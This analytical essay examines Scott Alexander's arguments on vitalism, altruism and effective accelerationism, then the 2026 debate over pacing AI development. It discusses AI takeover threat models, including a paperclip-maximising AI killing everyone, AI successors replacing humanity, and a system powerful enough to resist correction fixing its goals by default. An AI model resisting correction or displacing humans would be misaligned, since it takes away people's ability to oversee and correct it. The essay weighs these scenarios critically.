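Alexander doubts that most vitalists have thought much about what they would fund. In *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers*, he complains that vitalist bloggers spend most of their energy criticising altruists and never practise vitalism. He suspects vitalists in general, not only those who defend war, of signalling, which means acting to show others what they are like. Effective altruists try to restrain their signalling by calculating what does the most good, though Alexander acknowledges the complaint that calculation creates new ways to show off, such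 as caring about shrimp.

As with the arguments for war, a vain motive does not refute the view. Alexander should agree, because he suggests that all values may be pretence at some level, including his own sense of responsibility when he makes himself do his taxes. If this does not discredit altruism, it does not discredit vitalism either. The charge of vanity is more useful as a warning about choosing causes, since the cause that makes someone look toughest may do little to strengthen society. It also does not seem to apply to Chappell's perfectionists, because funding a talent search or an opera house does not make anyone look especially tough.

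Alexander challenges vitalists "to pretend to really try", an idea from Katja Grace's *In praise of pretending to really try*. He does not ask them to stop pretending, which he thinks is impossible. Grace was answering Ben Kuhn, who had criticised effective altruists for pretending to really try. By her definition, people really try when they direct all their effort towards whatever they expect to work best. They pretend to try when they act to give observers that impression. They pretend to really try when they do this for observers who have high standards and check whether the actions make sense.

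Grace argues that this can be almost as good as really trying. People could once look charitable by giving money to any charity. After enough critics point out that this may achieve very little, anyone who wants to look charitable has to choose more carefully. A community can keep raising its standards this way, but it cannot easily make its members stop caring what others think.

Vitalists who accepted the challenge would have to find projects that really make humanity stronger. Alexander predicts that few would manage to spend more than about 10% of their time, energy or money on these projects, just as most effective altruists spend no more than that on altruism. He thinks this would teach them some humility. He expects most of the practical disagreement to disappear, leaving something like the present difference between effective altruism and progress studies, a movement that aims to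 understand what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and to speed it up. He calls the two groups "natural coalition partners on most topics".

The comparison fits vitalists who want a more capable humanity, since growth and technology would be their main causes too. It fits Panickssery's vitalists less well, because they might join effective altruists in funding a brilliant scientist but would also want to cut programmes for the sick and the poor that altruists value.

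Jason Crawford, who writes about progress, raised a different difficulty in a comment on Alexander's earlier post about Nietzsche. Before the First World War, he wrote, people naively believed that advances in science and industry would naturally make people more moral. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet thought that prosperity would incline people towards humanity and justice. The world wars shattered this belief. If Crawford is right, altruists who join a coalition for progress still have to pay attention to what people do with their new strength.

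### The grooming gangs post

In early 2025 Alexander went further and argued in *Everyone's A Based Post-Christian Vitalist Until The Grooming Gangs Show Up* that nobody is really a pitiless vitalist. He wrote it when the political right was again angry about gangs that had sexually abused children in Britain. By his account, the police had deliberately ignored the gangs for years because most of the perpetrators were Pakistani and officers feared seeming racist.

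Alexander thought the anger was justified, but he noticed that some of the angriest people usually mocked any concern for poor children abroad. They also no longer argued that capitalism would solve the problem, that every attempt to help backfires, or that caring about people with no particular talents is an attack on human greatness. He concluded that people all start with similar but contradictory moral impulses and use moral philosophy to reconcile them. For most people, he thought, those impulses can include compassion for distant strangers.

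Several readers offered group loyalty as another explanation. Many of the victims were white British girls, and people who identify with them and dislike Pakistani immigrants could be furious without caring about strangers in general. Alexander replied that his argument wouldn't work against anyone who openly admitted this, but he thinks very few people see themselves that way. He added that plenty of white children suffer in other ways. But people's opinions of themselves are weak evidence of their motives, and Alexander should agree, since he thinks vitalists are mistaken about theirs.

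A better test would be whether the same people care about similar victims from a different group. Alexander comes close to proposing this test when he recommends Bedari, a charity that works mostly in Pakistan to prevent domestic abuse. Compassion would be the more likely explanation if the people who were angry about Britain also wanted to help abused Pakistanis, and loyalty if they had no interest. Some may have been angry mainly at the police, out of a sense of justice different from both.

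Even if Alexander is right that vitalists feel compassion, some could follow Nietzsche and treat it as a habit left over from Christianity that a stronger person would overcome. Others might accept the feeling and still prefer to help the gifted. They would have to give the 250 children in the invented example some weight, but they would still choose the talent search if they valued one exceptional person as much as 50,000 ordinary people.

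## Advanced AI and the split between effective altruists and accelerationists

Unlike the vitalist bloggers Alexander complains about, effective accelerationists have a practical programme. Applying his argument about altruism and vitalism to them extends it further than he did.

### What accelerationists value

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos, whom journalists later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, introduced effective accelerationism in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the first reactions as a mix of praise, criticism and bafflement. In a conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the founders bonded by making fun of effective altruists and AI safety, which they associated with people who want to control everyone else.

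The founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), starts from physics. Living things capture energy and use it up, and according to a theory by the physicist Jeremy England, matter tends to arrange itself in ways that do this better. The founders conclude that the universe favours life, then intelligent life, then civilisations that are good at finding resources. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to wherever people can use them. They argue that society is too complicated for regulators to steer, so people should be free to experiment. In their view, supporters of e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

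A contributor to the online discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* objects that something isn't good just because the universe tends to do it. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body will feed younger living things. The objection is sound, but it does not refute the economic argument. Free experiment may well find more uses for a technology than planners would, though those uses may not be good for people, because competition rewards whatever gains the most resources.

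A civilisation that captures more energy can achieve more of its goals, so e/acc is close to vitalism as Alexander defines it. But its founders have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they value intelligence in a computer as much as intelligence in a brain. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars.

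The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is closer to the older vitalists. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he says that "everything good is downstream of growth" and counts Nietzsche's Last Man among his enemies. But he wants more humans, and Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) describes his vision of 50 billion people settling other planets. He still seems to stand by the manifesto, since in January 2026 his firm reissued a 2023 podcast about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

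Other supporters interpret e/acc differently. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes it as a revival of transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology. The *Notes*, however, reject transhumanism as the only moral path because it puts humans at the centre. An altruist could therefore share Andreessen's hopes for the future and still find Verdon's alarming.

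### Should the future be human?

Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) begins with a quarrel at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered that he was pro-human. Alexander at first thought that the values of Page and e/acc could not be reconciled with those of Musk and the effective altruists, but he found that he could take either side, depending on what the AIs were like.

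In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs live peacefully alongside humans, and some humans and AIs merge into cyborgs. The AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about politics and build monuments to great robots of the past. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects an outcome somewhere between the two.

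The paperclip AI would be extremely strong by the definition Alexander gave later that year, because it achieves its goal and wins its war against humanity. A vitalist who finds its galaxy worthless must therefore value something besides strength. Alexander suggests three things that an AI ought to have if it takes over from humanity as the main shaper of the future.

Alexander starts with consciousness. The e/acc founders see no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete it. He is less sure, because consciousness might come with only a few kinds of information processing, and in humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, which AIs do not have. Neither argument settles the question. Evolution has produced conscious animals, but this does not show that an unconscious machine would lose to them, and brain waves may be only one route to consciousness.

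Alexander would also accept successors more readily if they were distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model like GPT already run separately, but together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. His last test is whether they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even an AI built only to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make them. But music may be an accident of how human brains developed, so an AI built for a single purpose might have none.

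Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI, but Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. He points out that people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even where surgeons could have managed it. (Pacemakers and cochlear implants are partial exceptions, though they mostly restore lost abilities.) A real merger would mean rewiring the brain until it was hardly the same brain, and the merger might not help for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today the human adds nothing.

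Even if the AIs passed every test, Alexander would still feel some resistance to letting them replace humanity. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than we are, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. His reason is that everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to let AI replace humanity if it did so without force.

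The alien example is a good argument against violent replacement, but peaceful replacement is a harder case. If people stopped having children because they preferred the company of machines, this need not violate anyone's rights, and Musk and Page could still disagree about whether something terrible had happened.

Alexander concludes that an acceptable successor will not appear by default. The work needed to create one is the same as the work needed to trust an AI with decisions about humanity's fate, so people on both sides should want it done. He later makes a similar argument about altruists and vitalists, who also have different ends but need many of the same things first.

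### Separating facts from values

People can disagree about how fast to develop AI because they disagree about how likely it is to end in catastrophe, which is a question of fact. They can also disagree about whether a future without humans could be good, which is a question of values. These disagreements often go together, but they don't have to. Someone who would welcome worthy successors might still want to slow down for fear of getting the paperclip AI instead, and someone who wants humans to settle the galaxy might want to hurry because they think the danger is small.

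A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the main dispute with e/acc is factual. In the commenter's view, Verdon agrees that a world with less consciousness would be worth less, but he trusts markets to keep AI from producing one. If so, evidence that markets were rewarding dangerous AI ought to change his mind, although it wouldn't persuade anyone who thought that whatever wins deserves to win.

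In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sees "no realistic path" to AI killing everyone for at least three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Neither argues that human extinction would be acceptable, so their disagreement is mostly factual.

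### The price of a year's delay

Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year costs the world a benefit b, and that the whole future is worth V if things go well. If the delay lowers the risk of losing everything by Δp, it is worthwhile when:

Δp × V > b, or Δp > b / V

If the future is worth 10,000 times one year's benefit, the delay has to reduce the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the future is worth only 40 times that benefit, perhaps because the person deciding counts only the remaining lives of people alive today, the reduction has to be more than 2.5 percentage points.

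The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a far bigger future in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space quickly, even though every second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

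The calculation changes if AI could cure ageing and disease and only people alive today count. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay would deprive those people of nearly everything they stood to gain. The threshold is then about 0.7 percentage points. Andreessen makes the moral version of this argument when he says that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. But people who die in a catastrophe also lose the extra years of life AI could have given them, so the argument supports speed only if another year of safety work would achieve little.

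The formula is the same whether V measures happiness or strength. Values matter because they determine what counts as losing everything. Suppose someone thinks that a future run by successor AI would be worth a fraction s of a good human future. Preventing a takeover then gains only (1 − s)V, and the condition becomes:

Δp > b / [(1 − s)V]

If s is 0.9, the thresholds rise tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 points and from 2.5 to 25 points. If s is 1, no reduction in takeover risk can justify any delay. So someone like Page and someone like Musk could accept the same forecasts and still reach opposite conclusions about delay.

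A delay might also become permanent. If there is a 1% chance of this, and it would destroy the whole value of the future, the thresholds rise by one percentage point, which is far more than the original 0.01. This exaggerates the loss, since people could still live good lives without advanced AI. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger is small because people are unlikely to forget about a technology as useful as AI. She compares those who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

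### The 2026 dispute over pace

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, feels the harm of delay personally. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. That November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first main stage of building a model) by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend, and to protect it better against theft.

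Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it.

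Lifland welcomes the delay but estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, especially with China. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can use up much of one company's lead without slowing the field much.

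Under the formula, even a small reduction in risk would seem to justify such a delay. If the delay postponed all of AI's benefits by six weeks, it would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points when the future is worth 40 years of benefit, or 0.001 points when it is worth 10,000 years. If the true delay is two or three days, the first threshold falls to about 0.02 points. Better security might plausibly reduce the risk by that much, but nobody has measured its effect.

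On the other side, Decker had argued earlier in November that if the leading companies paused, their rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He accepts that companies may need to delay when something looks dangerous, but thinks they need a lead to do so. Some accelerationists may even see a benefit in slowing down. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A disaster that led governments to ban AI research would set accelerationists back more than a few months of caution would.

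Alexander takes the risk from AI seriously. In October 2026 he published *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, after the psychologist had argued that AI might not be so dangerous. But soon afterwards, in "Against SURA" (short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), he criticised people who want safety-minded companies to stop even if nobody else does. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his position: he prefers a global pause, but because he thinks this will probably not happen, he also wants to protect a fallback in which the most careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe.

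In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this fallback is in practice the same as the accelerationists' plan, because in both, people who believe they are the good guys hurry to build powerful AI before the bad guys do. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has long admired Alexander, whose older essays urged people to use only methods they would want their opponents to use too.

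Alexander's answer appears in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he says people who fail to get either should not surrender, just as people who hate war don't have to tell Ukraine to lay down its arms. Pace prefers a comparison in which a drug cartel plans to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first and restore democracy later. He says the government should arrest them both.

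Which comparison fits better depends on how much safer the careful companies are. Suppose their AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and their rivals' AI a 40% risk. Suppose also that a global pause would remove the risk, and that the chance of a pause is 10%. If the careful companies keep building, the overall risk is 0.9 × 20%, or 18%. If they quit, their rivals will continue unless there is a pause, so quitting lowers the overall risk only if it raises the chance of a pause above 55%. But if the careful companies' AI carries a 38% risk, quitting only has to raise that chance above about 15%.

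Companies also have options besides racing and quitting. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals do not pause too. Amodei's delay is a much weaker step in the same direction. A company that tried Irving's pause would also learn something about how its rivals respond, which neither Alexander nor his critics can know in advance.

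Almost everyone in this argument wants humanity to survive. Alexander, Buterin, Pace and Grace seem to have similar values but disagree sharply about strategy, so agreeing on goals would not settle how fast to develop advanced AI.

### Whether the final differences can wait

Alexander's advice to leave the final differences until after the Singularity depends on every project still needing human workers and scientists until then. Advanced AI could end that need by doing the work and making the discoveries itself. Buterin says that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and are proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, in 2026. He adds that some people think an AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away.

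Developers also have to give AI systems goals before anyone knows what those systems will become. If a system becomes powerful enough to resist correction, its goals could determine the answer to the final question by default. Replacing humanity would be especially hard to reverse because no people would be left to reconsider it.

This weakens Alexander's advice, but altruists and vitalists still don't have to agree on an ideal future now. They could agree to build AI that leaves the decision open, which fits Alexander's conclusion in *Should The Future Be Human?* and would probably suit any vitalist who wants humans to settle the stars. Verdon has less reason to accept. He expects attempts at central control to fail, and he thinks attachment to the human form holds intelligence back. In his view, intelligence spreads more slowly while humans keep their options open, so a promise to decide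 later already gives the other side much of what it wants.
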